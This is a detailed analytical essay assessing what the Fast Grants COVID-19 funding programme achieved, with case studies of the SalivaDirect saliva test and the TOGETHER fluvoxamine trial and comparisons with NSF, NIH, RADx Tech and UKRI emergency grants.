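Scientists had made similar complaints about funders in the NSF survey nearly two decades earlier. Many grant-holders wrote that they spent too long on proposals, and many said they proposed less risky projects because they could not be sure of getting results before the money ran out. However, Shapley found that their impressions of the system could be wrong. Some believed that younger scientists were being squeezed out, but younger scientists' share of awards had held at about a fifth since the 1990s. A score of 5 out of 10 shows that respondents were dissatisfied, but it is weak evidence about how well the funders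 performed.

Collison admitted to Klein that it would not be completely unreasonable to think committees know better than scientists what scientists should work on. The survey cannot settle this, because it recorded what scientists would like to do but did not measure whether the results would be better.

### Following the rejected applicants

Rejected applicants would have provided the best evidence of what the grants changed. Fast Grants turned down more than 5,000 applications, many of them strong, and its software had recorded the reviewers' scores. The founders could have asked, for example, the 130 lowest-scoring recipients and the 130 highest-scoring rejected applicants a year later whether their projects had gone ahead, when they had started and who had funded them.

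The two groups would have been similar in quality, so a large difference in their outcomes would probably be due to the grant. If 95 per cent of the winners' projects went ahead and 60 per cent of the losers' did, about 35 per cent of projects near the line would have needed the grant to go ahead, give or take nine percentage points if everyone answered. For projects that would have gone ahead anyway, the gap between the two groups' starting dates would show how much time the money had saved.

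This method would have been hard to apply to Fast Grants, which had no fixed cut-off score. The programme also put many rejected applicants in touch with other donors, so some of them got money because they had applied. Comparing them with recipients would then understate how much a Fast Grant helped relative to never having applied. Whenever new money arrived, the programme could have drawn lots among the proposals that had narrowly missed out, which would have taken a few minutes and given a cleaner comparison.

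Rejected applicants are harder to survey than winners, but it can be done. In 1987 NSF sent a questionnaire to 14,282 people whose proposals it had funded or declined, and 64 per cent replied. The founders could also have learned a good deal without a survey, because preprints, journal papers and clinical trial registrations are public. Anyone with the list of rejected applicants could still look up in these records which of their projects went ahead.

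## What the funded projects led to

A few Fast Grants are easy to follow because researchers publish the results of drug trials and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical tests, publishes its decisions. The founders' two best-known successes are a saliva test from Yale University and a trial of cheap existing drugs in Brazil. The founders chose these examples after seeing which projects had gone well, so the typical grant probably achieved much less. In the a16z retrospective, they acknowledged that many of their grants did not appear to have led to useful discoveries, and argued that any funder who takes risks should expect this.

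### The saliva test

Early in the pandemic, most COVID-19 tests began with a health worker pushing a long swab through the patient's nose to the back of the throat. Swabs ran short, as did the kits laboratories used to extract the virus's genetic material for testing.

Anne Wyllie, Nathan Grubaugh and their colleagues at the Yale School of Public Health developed SalivaDirect, a test that needed neither. The patient spits into a sterile container. The laboratory then adds an enzyme, heats the sample and runs it through PCR, the standard method of copying genetic material until a machine can detect it. Wyllie, Choate and colleagues estimate in *Scalable solutions for global health* (2024) that the materials cost between $1.21 and $4.39 per test. The team published the method, and laboratories could buy the ingredients from several suppliers.

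In the team's own comparison, SalivaDirect agreed with 94 per cent of positive swab results, but the comparison included fewer than 40 pairs of samples from infected people. *Saliva as alternative to naso-oropharyngeal swab for SARS-CoV-2 detection by RT-qPCR* is a better check because it compared 517 pairs. In that study, SalivaDirect detected the virus in 91 per cent of people whose swabs were positive and was negative for 99 per cent of people whose swabs were negative. Swabs also miss some infections, and when the researchers counted anyone with a positive result from either sample as infected, the two methods performed about equally well.

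The FDA authorised SalivaDirect for emergency use on 15 August 2020, four months after the first Fast Grants. According to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, it was the fifth saliva test the agency had authorised, so its main advance was making saliva testing cheaper and less vulnerable to shortages. The FDA also let Yale decide which laboratories could use the test, and more than 200 eventually joined.

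Wyllie and colleagues count over 6.5 million tests by May 2024. Borfitz (2022), *Lab Network Could Help Expand Access To Saliva-Based Testing*, reports more than seven million by August 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the later count, but both sources put the total in the millions. The laboratories could have run many more tests, since at their stated capacity of 133,000 a day, 6.5 million would have taken about seven weeks.

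Wyllie and colleagues also report that less than 0.01 per cent of tests gave false results. That figure includes only the errors that laboratories reported, and most people with a wrong result never find out. The study of 517 pairs is a much better guide to accuracy.

The founders of Fast Grants used SalivaDirect to illustrate their survey finding that much of the funded work would not have happened without their grants. They wrote that Yale's School of Public Health had not been able to fund the project in time. But the National Basketball Association (NBA) gave it $500,000 in May 2020, as much as the largest grant Fast Grants then offered, and Borfitz calls the NBA the project's first major supporter. NBA players and staff also supplied about 3,800 saliva samples, only 12 of which gave invalid results. Wyllie recalled that the team could not get money from NIH or almost anywhere else at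 the time.

Fast Grants also contributed early on. It lists an award to Grubaugh for new testing strategies and virus sequencing but doesn't give the amount. Later, the company Tempus Labs paid for work on a home collection kit, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid some salaries. Because the team had money and samples from the NBA, it would probably have developed the test without Fast Grants, though perhaps more slowly. The University of Illinois had a similar saliva test that also skipped the extraction step, but the university did not share the method openly.

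NIH eventually supported the project with a $3.2 million award to SalivaDirect, Inc., a non-profit that the researchers had spun out of Yale in 2023 (Yale Daily News, 2023). In July 2024, the FDA transferred the authorisation for the home collection kit from Yale to the non-profit (FDA, 2024). The test was still under an emergency authorisation, and the team was seeking full clearance and developing similar tests for influenza and other respiratory viruses.

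### The TOGETHER trial

Edward Mills, who received the largest Fast Grant, co-leads the TOGETHER trial. It tested whether existing drugs could keep people with early COVID-19 out of hospital, at 11 sites in Brazil.

An ordinary trial compares one drug with a placebo. TOGETHER was an adaptive platform trial, in which several drugs share the same clinics, rules and placebo group. The researchers look at the results at planned points, drop drugs that seem useless, stop early if one clearly works, and add new ones. Sharing a placebo group also reduces the number of participants needed. Three separate trials with 700 people in each group would need 4,200 participants, while a platform testing the same three drugs would need 2,800.

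The trial's best-known result concerned fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant that may also reduce inflammation. Between January and August 2021, Reis, Moreira-Silva and colleagues randomly assigned 741 high-risk patients to fluvoxamine and 756 to a placebo (*Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care*, 2021). They counted how many spent more than six hours in a COVID-19 emergency unit, or had to go to hospital, within 28 days.

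In the fluvoxamine group, 79 patients (11 per cent) did so, compared with 119 (16 per cent) in the placebo group. Fluvoxamine cut the risk by about a third, with a plausible range of 12 to 48 per cent, so treating about 20 such patients would spare one of them. Seventeen patients died in the fluvoxamine group and 25 in the placebo group, too few to tell whether the drug saves lives.

The founders had been more optimistic in June 2021. They wrote that an interim analysis suggested a common generic drug, probably fluvoxamine, might reduce hospitalisation by about 40 per cent. Early results often exaggerate a benefit, because researchers are most likely to announce them when chance has made a drug look good.

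TOGETHER was also cheap. Mills said in The Hospitalist's *Antidepressant may cut COVID-19-related hospitalization* that the team had screened more than 12,000 patients and enrolled 4,000 to test nine treatments, on a total budget of less than $8 million. That is under $2,000 per enrolled patient. David Boulware of the University of Minnesota told The Hospitalist that ACTIV-6, an NIH trial of several existing drugs, was a $110 million project.

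Boulware asked the FDA to authorise fluvoxamine for COVID-19, and the agency refused in May 2022. It concluded that the data were "insufficient" to show that the drug may be effective (Leo and Erman, 2022, *FDA declines to authorize common antidepressant as COVID treatment*). The FDA objected that the result came mainly from fewer emergency visits of over six hours, and doubted whether six hours was a meaningful threshold (Managed Healthcare Executive, *FDA declines EUA for fluvoxamine for COVID-19*).

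Reis and colleagues had explained that they made this choice because hospitals in the region were full during the worst waves, so emergency units with 50 to 80 beds kept patients for days and gave them oxygen and ventilation. By their count, 87 per cent of the events were hospitalisations. Their disagreement with the FDA was partly about what counts as being in hospital.

Later trials did not settle whether fluvoxamine works. ACTIV-6 tested two doses in the United States, and neither sped up recovery, the trial's main measure. *A systematic review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment* also gives the number of patients who needed further medical care, which is closer to what TOGETHER measured.

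| Trial | Dose, twice daily | Events with fluvoxamine | Events with placebo | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER | 100 mg | 79 of 741 (10.7 per cent) | 119 of 756 (15.7 per cent) | 0.68 |
| ACTIV-6, lower dose | 50 mg | 27 of 646 (4.2 per cent) | 26 of 588 (4.4 per cent) | 0.95 |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose | 100 mg | 14 of 589 (2.4 per cent) | 21 of 586 (3.6 per cent) | 0.66 |

At the dose TOGETHER used, ACTIV-6 found almost the same relative reduction. But with only 35 events in total, the true effect could plausibly range from a two-thirds reduction to an increase of about 30 per cent. ACTIV-6's patients were also at much lower risk than TOGETHER's, so even if the reduction were real, doctors would have to treat about 83 people like them to prevent one event, compared with 20 in TOGETHER.

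Other researchers struggled to collect enough data as vaccines spread. The STOP COVID 2 trial aimed for 1,100 participants but closed early because recruitment was falling and few participants were getting worse, according to *An Overview of Fluvoxamine and its Use in SARS-CoV-2 Treatment*. COVID-OUT, a Minnesota trial that TOGETHER's funders also supported, finished but found no benefit from fluvoxamine, according to *Repurposed Medicines for Viruses With Epidemic or Pandemic Potential* (2026).

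Reviewers who combined the trials disagree. *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration* (2023) pooled six of them and found no statistically significant effect, though its best estimate was that the drug cut the odds of getting worse by about a fifth. *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19* (2024) concluded that the drug helps, especially at 200 mg or more a day. Fluvoxamine may have modestly helped unvaccinated people at high risk, but the evidence is weaker than it looked in October 2021. Some health authorities had acted on the early evidence by then or soon after, and Borthwick reported in January 2022 that Ontario had added the drug to its guidelines.

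The grant still paid for a large, well-run trial at a low price. TOGETHER also tested hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, which many doctors were prescribing without good evidence, and showing that a popular drug does not work can do a lot of good. Mills told Borthwick that a traditional funder would not have paid for TOGETHER, and that fast money helped the team start recruiting quickly in Brazil. But Mills had good reason to praise his funder, and the Rainwater Charitable Foundation shared the cost of the fluvoxamine study.

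### Drug trials that hardly started

Fast Grants had much less success with drug trials in the United States. The founders funded a number of them, hoping to find an approved drug that also worked against COVID-19, and were disappointed that "very few trials actually happened". They mostly blamed institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. University safety offices were also often slow to approve laboratory work.

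The founders do not say how many trials they funded or which ones stalled, so nobody can work out a failure rate. The programme's website lists several planned American trials, including one at the University of Michigan on whether hospital patients with COVID-19 should stop taking two common types of blood pressure medicine, and one at Yale on whether a drug called sobetirome could keep patients off ventilators. The Audacious Project reported that one American trial, led by Bert Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University, began testing alpha-blockers, another type of blood pressure drug, within two months of his receiving the grant.

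A fast grant saves time only if the project is waiting for money. Suppose a trial needs six months to find funding and four months to get ethical approval, and the researchers pursue both at once. They can start after six months. A grant on the first day would let them start after four, saving two months. If approval takes eight months, the grant saves nothing. If the researchers cannot seek approval until they have the money, the two delays add up, and the grant saves the full six months.

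Ethical review does not have to take so long. TOGETHER needed approval from local and national boards in Brazil and from another board in Canada, yet it enrolled its first patient on 2 June 2020. The founders argue that trials of approved drugs can be fairly safe. That is a better reason for boards to decide quickly than to skip review, since an approved drug can still be dangerous in a new group of patients. Fluvoxamine, for example, changes how the body processes several other medicines, including the antipsychotic clozapine.

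Fast Grants could have asked applicants which approvals they still needed and favoured those who already had them. It did this to some extent by requiring that the work had already begun, but a scientist can work on a drug in the laboratory for months before seeking approval to give it to patients.

### Tracking new variants

Scientists can spot new variants and see where they are spreading by reading the genetic code of virus samples from patients. In late 2020 and early 2021, as more contagious variants took hold, the founders were surprised by how little of this sequencing the United States was doing. Fast Grants paid several leading laboratories to do more, and the founders say it "helped enable roughly a sixfold increase" in American surveillance sequencing around the beginning of 2021.

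The increase may well be real, but the founders do not give the number of samples before or after it, or say how many came from laboratories they had funded. They also do not claim that Fast Grants caused all of it. They say their grants arrived before other funders had stepped up, which implies that others did so later and may account for some of the increase.

Suppose the country went from sequencing 1,000 samples a week to 6,000. Fast Grants would deserve much of the credit if the funded laboratories added 4,000 of the extra 5,000, but a tenth at most if they added 500. Laboratories usually submit these sequences to public databases under their own names, so someone could still count how many the funded ones added. Even a large share would not show that patients benefited, because finding a variant early helps them only if health officials or drug makers act on it.

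Still, sequencing was a good use of rapid funding. The laboratories already had the machines and skills, and they did not have to recruit patients or give anyone a new drug, so a grant could increase their output within weeks.

### Vaccines

The founders concede that Fast Grants did not speed up the arrival of vaccines, although its website lists at least ten projects to develop or test them. They credit NIH with some of the essential groundwork. Before 2020, three NIH grants had funded work at the University of Texas at Austin that produced a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein, which both Moderna and BioNTech used in their vaccines. Vaccine research, the most valuable research of the pandemic, thus depended partly on grants that a slow public agency had made years earlier.

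John Bell's work in Ottawa shows how hard it was for a new project to catch up. His team published its vaccine results in December 2021, a year after people began receiving other vaccines. A single dose had produced a strong immune response in mice and monkeys. The project also produced a biosensor that laboratories around the world have used to screen drugs, and the team's early data led to a major grant from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the country's public funder of medical research. The same agency later funded Jonathan Maguire's study of children and families.

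The public funder might have supported both projects anyway, or it might have done so because of the early data that Fast Grants paid for. Either way, a small private grant helped the scientists begin before the larger public one arrived.

The work on a vaccine against all coronaviruses was a longer-term project. In June 2021, the founders described the research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) as speculative. When the programme announced more money for such research that December, Cowen told George Mason University that the researchers had "some initial promising results". Many vaccines look promising at that stage and later fail, so the announcement shows what Fast Grants was willing to fund, but not yet that the vaccine works. A few months' delay would also matter less for this work than it did in April 2020, unless a dangerous new coronavirus appeared in the meantime.

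### Counting papers

By June 2021, the founders had found about 356 papers on Google Scholar that credited Fast Grants, or roughly 1.4 per grant. The total must have grown since, because many projects were still under way. The papers are good evidence that recipients did research and published it, which is useful because the programme asked for so little reporting.

The number of papers that acknowledge Fast Grants is weak evidence of what the money changed. Scientists usually thank everyone who supported a paper, so a grant that paid for most of an experiment and one that paid for a few chemicals can get the same acknowledgement. A search may also count a preprint and its journal version as two papers. A laboratory that would have published ten papers on COVID-19 without Fast Grants could still thank the programme in all ten.

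The founders also point to several highly cited papers by recipients. Citations are a rough guide to whether other scientists found a paper useful. But Fast Grants reviewers favoured people with strong laboratories and good track records, who tend to write highly cited papers regardless of who funds them.

One of the founders' examples is a 2020 Nature paper by Gordon and colleagues, from Nevan Krogan's laboratory at UCSF. It mapped how the virus's proteins attach to human ones and suggested drugs that might interfere. The team had posted a preprint with the original map in March 2020, about two weeks before Fast Grants opened. The grant may have paid for revisions or later experiments.

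## How public emergency programmes compared

Public agencies in the United States and Britain also tried to fund COVID-19 research quickly in 2020, with far more money than Fast Grants and stricter rules for spending it. Some took weeks to decide and others took months. Before Fast Grants opened on 7 April, British public funders were already paying for the Oxford vaccine and a drug trial that may have saved a million lives.

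### Staff decisions at the National Science Foundation

NSF has two types of rapid grant, RAPID and EAGER. The *National Science Foundation CARES Act Spending Plan* (2020) defines RAPID grants as funding for urgent research after disasters and other unexpected events, lasting no more than a year. EAGER grants pay for early work on untested ideas that could transform a field. A RAPID proposal is two to five pages long and must explain why the work is urgent. NSF's own programme officers decide on it and rarely consult outside reviewers, according to *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), which compared the British response with those of six foreign funders.

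IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) puts the usual time to funding at under a month for both types. Most federal science grants take 9 to 12 months. IFP, which published the essay, is a think tank that favours looser rules for science agencies.

On 27 March 2020, Congress gave NSF $75 million for COVID-19 grants and another $1 million to administer them, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Science Foundation CARES Act Spending Plan* (2020). In its *Dear Colleague Letter on the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), NSF invited proposals on subjects such as how the virus spreads and how to inform the public about it, but excluded medical and clinical research. By 20 May it had made more than 400 awards, according to NSF's *RAPID responders*. The first Fast Grants call produced just over 130 awards.

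By IFP's count, NSF made more than 800 pandemic grants worth $140 million in 2020, almost all through the two rapid routes. That is about three times as many grants as Fast Grants made, at a similar average size. RAPID grants could not exceed $200,000, and FABBS's *NSF Receives Funding in Stimulus* (2020) put the previous year's average at $89,000.

Iacono and Rissi (2021), in *Merit Review Digest*, report that RAPID awards rose from 142 in the 2019 financial year to 869 in 2020. NSF funded 91 per cent of RAPID proposals that year and 28 per cent of its competitive proposals overall, while Fast Grants funded about 4 per cent of its applications. NSF asked scientists to contact a programme officer before submitting a RAPID proposal, so officers could turn down ideas early, and the 91 per cent leaves out any ideas rejected at that stage.

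NSF had been making small grants through quick staff decisions for years. RAPID and EAGER replaced an earlier programme, the Small Grants for Exploratory Research, in 2009. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander evaluated the earlier programme in 2013 and found that about one grant in ten led to transformative results, according to David's essay *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*. That rate is encouraging, but David gives no matching figure for ordinary NSF grants, so it cannot show that quick staff decisions worked better than peer review. David also runs a foundation that makes small, fast grants, and the essay is partly an appeal for donations.

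Wagner and Alexander also found that officers used the programme less than they could have. When NSF launched RAPID and EAGER, its director urged officers to spend up to 5 per cent of their budgets on them. Even in 2020, the two together stayed below 3 per cent. David says the reason is unknown. Officers may be responding to the incentive Cowen described at large foundations, where an officer who funds a failure without outside reviewers has nobody to share the blame. If so, allowing officials to decide quickly will not be enough to make them do it.

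### NIH's larger and slower response

NIH spent about ten times as much as NSF on pandemic research in 2020, but NIH's grants peaked in September, four months after NSF's, by IFP's count. *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (Balaguru, Dun and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,108 grants worth $2.2 billion. NIH made only six of them in the first three months of 2020 and had made 240 by the end of June.

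They could match only 266 of the grants, or 24 per cent, to an NIH funding announcement. For these, the time from announcement to award averaged 151 days, with a median of 137. That includes the time scientists spent writing applications as well as NIH's turnaround time. The other grants belonged to ongoing projects, which NIH could add money to through an emergency route it had opened in February. Those grants could have been quicker or slower.

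For comparison, Balaguru and colleagues randomly sampled 20 grants from 2018 and 2019, which averaged 606 days. NIH often leaves ordinary announcements open for years, so some of that time probably passed before the scientists applied. NIH did speed up in 2020, but probably by less than this fourfold difference suggests.

They also criticise the choice of research topics. Just two of the 1,108 grants tested how well face masks worked, and two studied transmission in schools. They argue that political opinion took the place of evidence when scientists could not answer such basic questions.

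IFP attributes NIH's slowness largely to the law requiring outside review of most grants, but concedes this is probably not the only cause. NIH also kept roughly to its usual calendar, with spending rising towards September. Evidence from one NIH programme suggests that the calendar mattered at least as much as outside review.

### Outside review in 35 days

RADx (Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics) was NIH's $1.5 billion effort to increase COVID-19 testing. Its technology arm, RADx Tech, mostly funded companies developing tests. RADx Tech opened on 29 April 2020 (Schachter and Parrish, *RADx Tech*, 2021).

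*RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels* (Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues, 2021) describes how NIH's RADx Tech programme chose projects. An eight-member panel of business people, doctors and NIH managers read every application, usually within two days. About nine days after submission, NIH decided which applicants should continue. Those applicants then spent two weeks with a team of experts, who looked for problems and helped to improve the plan. A larger panel made a recommendation, and NIH made the final decision, on average 35 days after the application arrived.

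RADx Tech had funded 60 of its 703 applicants by then, or 8.5 per cent. Applicants reported spending an average of 53 hours on the form, so together they spent about 620 hours for each funded project, compared with 11 or 12 hours at Fast Grants. But a successful company could go on to win a large manufacturing contract, and the experts' help was valuable in itself.

RADx Tech also paid in stages. *The RADx Tech Deployment Core* describes a first grant to develop a working prototype and a later contract to expand manufacturing, with milestones along the way. NIH could therefore decide quickly without committing all the money at once.

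This speed depended on unusual effort. Members of the first panel sometimes spent more than 40 hours a week on applications for several weeks in a row. Tessier and colleagues found it easy to recruit experienced people because they wanted to help in the pandemic, a motive funders could not count on in an ordinary year. RADx also used a special legal authority that gave it more freedom than NIH's normal grant process. Every NIH institute has had that authority since 2020, but many had not used it when the Federation of American Scientists wrote its memo. NSF's officers had likewise made little use of their own freedom.

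IFP gives RADx Tech part of the credit for a doubling of test production around the turn of 2021. But the people who ran the programme wrote most of the accounts of it, and the Federation of American Scientists noted that nobody had yet assessed its overall impact.

### Britain's fast start and later delays

On 23 January 2020, Robin Shattock of Imperial College London emailed the head of the Medical Research Council, the part of UKRI that funds medicine, to ask for money to develop a vaccine. The council and the health ministry opened a joint call for proposals 12 days later, on 4 February, according to *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* (Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), an account by the council's own leaders. The council and ministry had to hold back the announcement for a few days because Britain left the European Union on 31 January.

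The council could start quickly because it had already run emergency funding calls for Ebola and Zika, much as Fast Grants could build on Emergent Ventures.

The first call closed on 13 February, and a panel assessed its 58 applications 18 days later. Panels assessed the second call's 213 applications 19 days after its deadline. Independent reviewers judged the science, but Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, made the final decisions, much as Cowen did at Fast Grants. The two calls gave about £25 million to 26 projects, including £2.6 million in March for the Oxford vaccine. They also funded RECOVERY, a hospital trial which showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saves the lives of some COVID-19 patients.

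A third call ran from the end of March to the end of June, with weekly panels and a target of ten days. It funded only 52 of about 650 applications, although money was not short. Chinnery and colleagues suspect that the short form encouraged weaker applications, and that some researchers presented their existing work as urgent. Collison, by contrast, thought the median Fast Grants application was very strong. Fast Grants may have attracted better proposals by insisting that the work had already begun. Its reviewers may also have missed weaknesses that a British panel would have noticed, because they had only a few minutes for most applications.

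UKRI's largest programme, the Agile Call, was much slower. It opened on 31 March 2020 to research on any aspect of the pandemic, including its economic and social effects. UKRI normally takes about four months to decide, but it initially aimed to do so within two weeks for this call, and later changed the target to six. Kolarz and colleagues, who reviewed the process for UKRI, surveyed all 665 lead investigators with awards from its COVID-19 programmes, and 442 replied. At most about 40 per cent of respondents had heard back within six weeks, and more than a third had waited over ten. The long waits were mostly on the Agile Call. None of the respondents funded through the Medical Research Council's rapid calls had waited more than ten weeks.

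UKRI's main calls received 6,363 applications, about as many as Fast Grants received, and funded 653 of them, or 10 per cent. Fast Grants had about 20 volunteers judge its applications quickly. UKRI sent roughly three-quarters of its applications to outside reviewers, a panel or both, and used much the same process for requests of £10,000 as for requests of £1 million. Its staff normally approached four or five scientists to get three reviews, but sometimes had to approach 20 or 30, partly because so many experts were applying for the money themselves.

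Many staff described exhaustion and burnout, and some of UKRI's councils rotated people out of the work when they could not continue. In the staff survey, 40 per cent said the workload was unsustainable but had not made the assessments less robust. They rated the shortage of reviewers' time as a bigger problem than their own workload.

Another long delay came from waiting for the Treasury to approve funding. UKRI had spent its initial budget and wanted to move £177 million from other work. UKRI approved the request on 23 July 2020, but the Treasury did not agree until 28 September, and then to only £120 million. UKRI officials estimated that well over 100 applications that had already passed review were stuck in the meantime.

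Unlike Fast Grants' figures, UKRI's turnaround times include the wait for money, because UKRI kept accepting applications while Fast Grants closed to new applicants when its money ran out.

### What the British money achieved

Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Impact evaluation of UKRI’s R&I funding response to COVID-19*, counted 1,194 awards worth £501 million. Of these, 376 were existing grants that UKRI let scientists redirect to COVID-19, through a procedure that took days or weeks. Fast Grants began partly because leading American scientists could not quickly get permission to redirect their own grants. If NIH had offered a similar procedure, many of them might not have needed a private grant.

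In the evaluation's survey, about 90 per cent of award holders said they had produced something intended to help with the pandemic, such as policy advice, data or a new technology. Seventy per cent said they had achieved results faster than in their previous projects. About a quarter named delays in getting or starting the award as a major obstacle.

The most impressive result came from the RECOVERY trial. By March 2021, dexamethasone had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. The trial received £2.1 million, or about £2 for each life saved, although Kolarz and colleagues point out that this figure excludes the earlier investment the trial relied on. Like the examples the founders of Fast Grants gave, RECOVERY was also selected because it succeeded, in this case from more than a thousand projects.

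Their estimate of the economic return is much weaker. They valued the faster reopening of schools and businesses at more than £1.7 trillion, and calculated that UKRI's money would have paid for itself about five times over if the research it funded deserved only 0.1 per cent of the credit. But they assumed the 0.1 per cent rather than measuring it, so the calculation shows only that a contribution that small would have justified the cost.

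This is still better evidence than the Fast Grants survey, partly because two-thirds of UKRI's award holders answered the 2021 questionnaire. The evaluators could not survey rejected applicants, because UKRI does not ask them for permission to share their contact details. So nobody knows how many of the British projects would have gone ahead without the money, and the American evidence has the same gap.

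### Whether public bodies can move fast

Several of the main public programmes were much faster than the Fast Grants founders' complaints about NIH would suggest, though none promised an answer in 48 hours.

| Programme | Awards | Average award | Success rate | Speed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | over 260 | about $192,000 | 4 per cent | 2 days promised, later 14 | Volunteer scientists, then Cowen |
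| NSF pandemic grants, 2020 | over 800 | at most $175,000 | 91 per cent for RAPID | Usually under a month | NSF staff |
| NIH pandemic grants, 2020 | 1,108 | about $2 million | Unknown | Median 137 days from announcement | Mostly outside reviewers |
| RADx Tech | 60 | Unknown | 8.5 per cent | Average 35 days | Business, medical and NIH panels |
| Medical Research Council rapid calls | 79 | about £910,000 | 8 per cent | 18 to 19 days to the panel in the first two calls | Outside reviewers and panels |
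| UKRI Agile Call | 515 | about £335,000 | 13 per cent | Often over ten weeks | Outside reviewers and panels |

Public bodies can move fast. Kolarz and colleagues found that the Dutch Research Council launched a call for urgent data collection and chose the projects within two weeks, using its own staff. The criticism that NIH's ordinary funding process was too slow for the spring of 2020 is still well supported.

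The faster public programmes either let staff decide on small grants or had panels that met often and dealt with a narrow subject. Several also had a procedure ready from an earlier emergency. The Agile Call struggled when it tried to fully review thousands of applications on every subject in a few weeks, a problem that private money would not have solved.

It is much harder to say which programme chose better projects, because their grants differed in purpose and size. NSF excluded medical research, so it avoided most of the difficulties of testing drugs on patients. RADx Tech funded companies with products to sell. The average NIH grant was about ten times the size of a Fast Grant, and a funder should probably take longer over $2 million than over $200,000. The fairest test would have been for programmes to judge the same set of proposals, but no two did.

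Counting papers would not settle the comparison either. *Machine Learning-based Analysis of Publications Funded by the National Institutes of Health* traced 2,401 NIH grants from 2020 and 2021 to 14,654 papers, of which only 2,764, or 19 per cent, were directly about COVID-19. The grants were worth $4.2 billion, according to *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, so NIH spent about $1.5 million per COVID-19 paper. Fast Grants spent about $140,000 per paper that credited it.

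Fast Grants' apparent tenfold advantage in efficiency on this measure is close to meaningless. Almost a third of NIH's money went to a type of grant that supports large research networks, and the most cited paper reported the main trial of Moderna's vaccine. A trial with tens of thousands of participants costs far more than a laboratory experiment and may still produce only one important paper.

The same data suggest that slower review does not spread money evenly. Five states received 50.6 per cent of NIH's COVID-19 funding. States are a crude measure of concentration, and some host organisations that coordinate national trials, but Fast Grants was clearly not the only programme to concentrate its money.

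### The public money behind Fast Grants

The success of Fast Grants depended on scientists who already had laboratories. Fortune (2023) notes that researchers were waiting to redirect federal grants they already held.

A university could use at most about $19,000 of an average Fast Grant for indirect costs such as buildings, safety staff, insurance and administration. It had to cover any shortfall from other sources, often public funds. If a laboratory that costs $1 million a year to run spent six months on COVID-19, a Fast Grant of $192,000 would cover less than 40 per cent of its costs for that period, even though the laboratory might not have switched to studying the virus without the grant.

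Fast Grants and NIH can claim some of the same results. The founders of Fast Grants use the map of how the virus's proteins attach to human ones as an example of their success, and Chandrabhatla and colleagues list the same paper among the ten most cited from NIH's COVID-19 grants. Both funders may have helped, but adding their claims together would count the paper twice.

Britain's successes also built on earlier public investment. Before 2020, the Oxford team had tested a vaccine against a related coronavirus in people, with public support. In the impact evaluation, Kolarz and colleagues found that almost all the projects they studied closely had benefited from earlier UKRI investment.

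Flexible long-term funding can be faster than even a rapid grant, because scientists do not have to apply before they start. The Medical Research Council's virus centre in Glasgow had long-term funding that it could redirect, and it sequenced and analysed Scotland's first confirmed Covid-19 case within 48 hours. Britain also set up a national sequencing consortium with £20 million, mostly from public bodies, while Fast Grants was helping to fill a gap in American sequencing.

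Fast Grants still mattered. Public agencies had paid for laboratories that could have worked on the virus at once, but left some of them waiting for permission or a fairly small amount of extra money. A private funder could achieve a lot by supplying that money. In a field without such laboratories, the same $192,000 would first have to pay for staff, space and equipment, and a 48-hour decision would remove only a small part of the delay.

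## Studies of short applications and light review

The founders of Fast Grants believed that longer reviews would have changed few of their decisions, but they did not report testing this. Researchers who study science funding have compared short reviews with long ones, and their results suggest that shortening applications reduces the accuracy of funding decisions fairly little, while using fewer reviewers reduces it rather more. Long reviews are also bad at choosing among good proposals, so shortening them reduces accuracy less than one might expect.

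### How long applicants spend

Australia's main public funder of medical research, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), received 3,727 proposals for project grants in March 2012. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, asked applicants how long they had worked on them and got usable answers for 632 proposals. The average proposal took 34 working days, counting everyone on the team. Over the whole round that is about 550 working years, which cost A$66 million in salaries, equal to 14 per cent of the council's total funding budget. The council funded about one proposal in five.

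Proposals that took ten days longer to prepare were, if anything, slightly less likely to be funded. The extra days may still have helped, since researchers may work longest on their weakest ideas. But applicants were bad at guessing which of their own proposals would succeed. In 92 of the 174 pairs where a researcher had one proposal funded and another rejected, the council had funded the one the researcher ranked lower.

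*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists, whose average proposal took the lead scientist 116 hours and colleagues another 55. This survey, too, found no link between the time spent on a proposal and its success.

Applicants spent more time on NHMRC proposals after the council simplified its form for 2014. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) puts the total at 614 working years, up 67 from 2012. The article gives the 2012 total as 574, probably a misprint for 547. A shorter form had seemed likely to save time, because the research plan filled only nine of a proposal's 80 to 120 pages.

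Cutting paperwork alone may not save applicants much time. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* draws on surveys in which applicants spent 30 per cent of their time on the main scientific argument, 28 per cent on reading, early data analysis and research design, and 22 per cent on budgets, data plans, letters of support and similar documents. A funder that drops the paperwork but still expects a polished research plan would therefore save applicants about a fifth of their time.

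### A scheme with 1,200-word proposals

The Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation (AusHSI) simplified both the application and the review. It gives healthcare professionals in Queensland up to A$80,000 for a one-year project with a researcher. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes its first four rounds. Applicants wrote at most 1,200 words and did not have to submit a track record. Two committee members independently marked each proposal "reject", "revise" or "accept for interview", taking 36 minutes on average. The committee then interviewed the best applicants for 20 minutes each and notified them within eight weeks of the deadline. It funded 21 of 228 eligible proposals.

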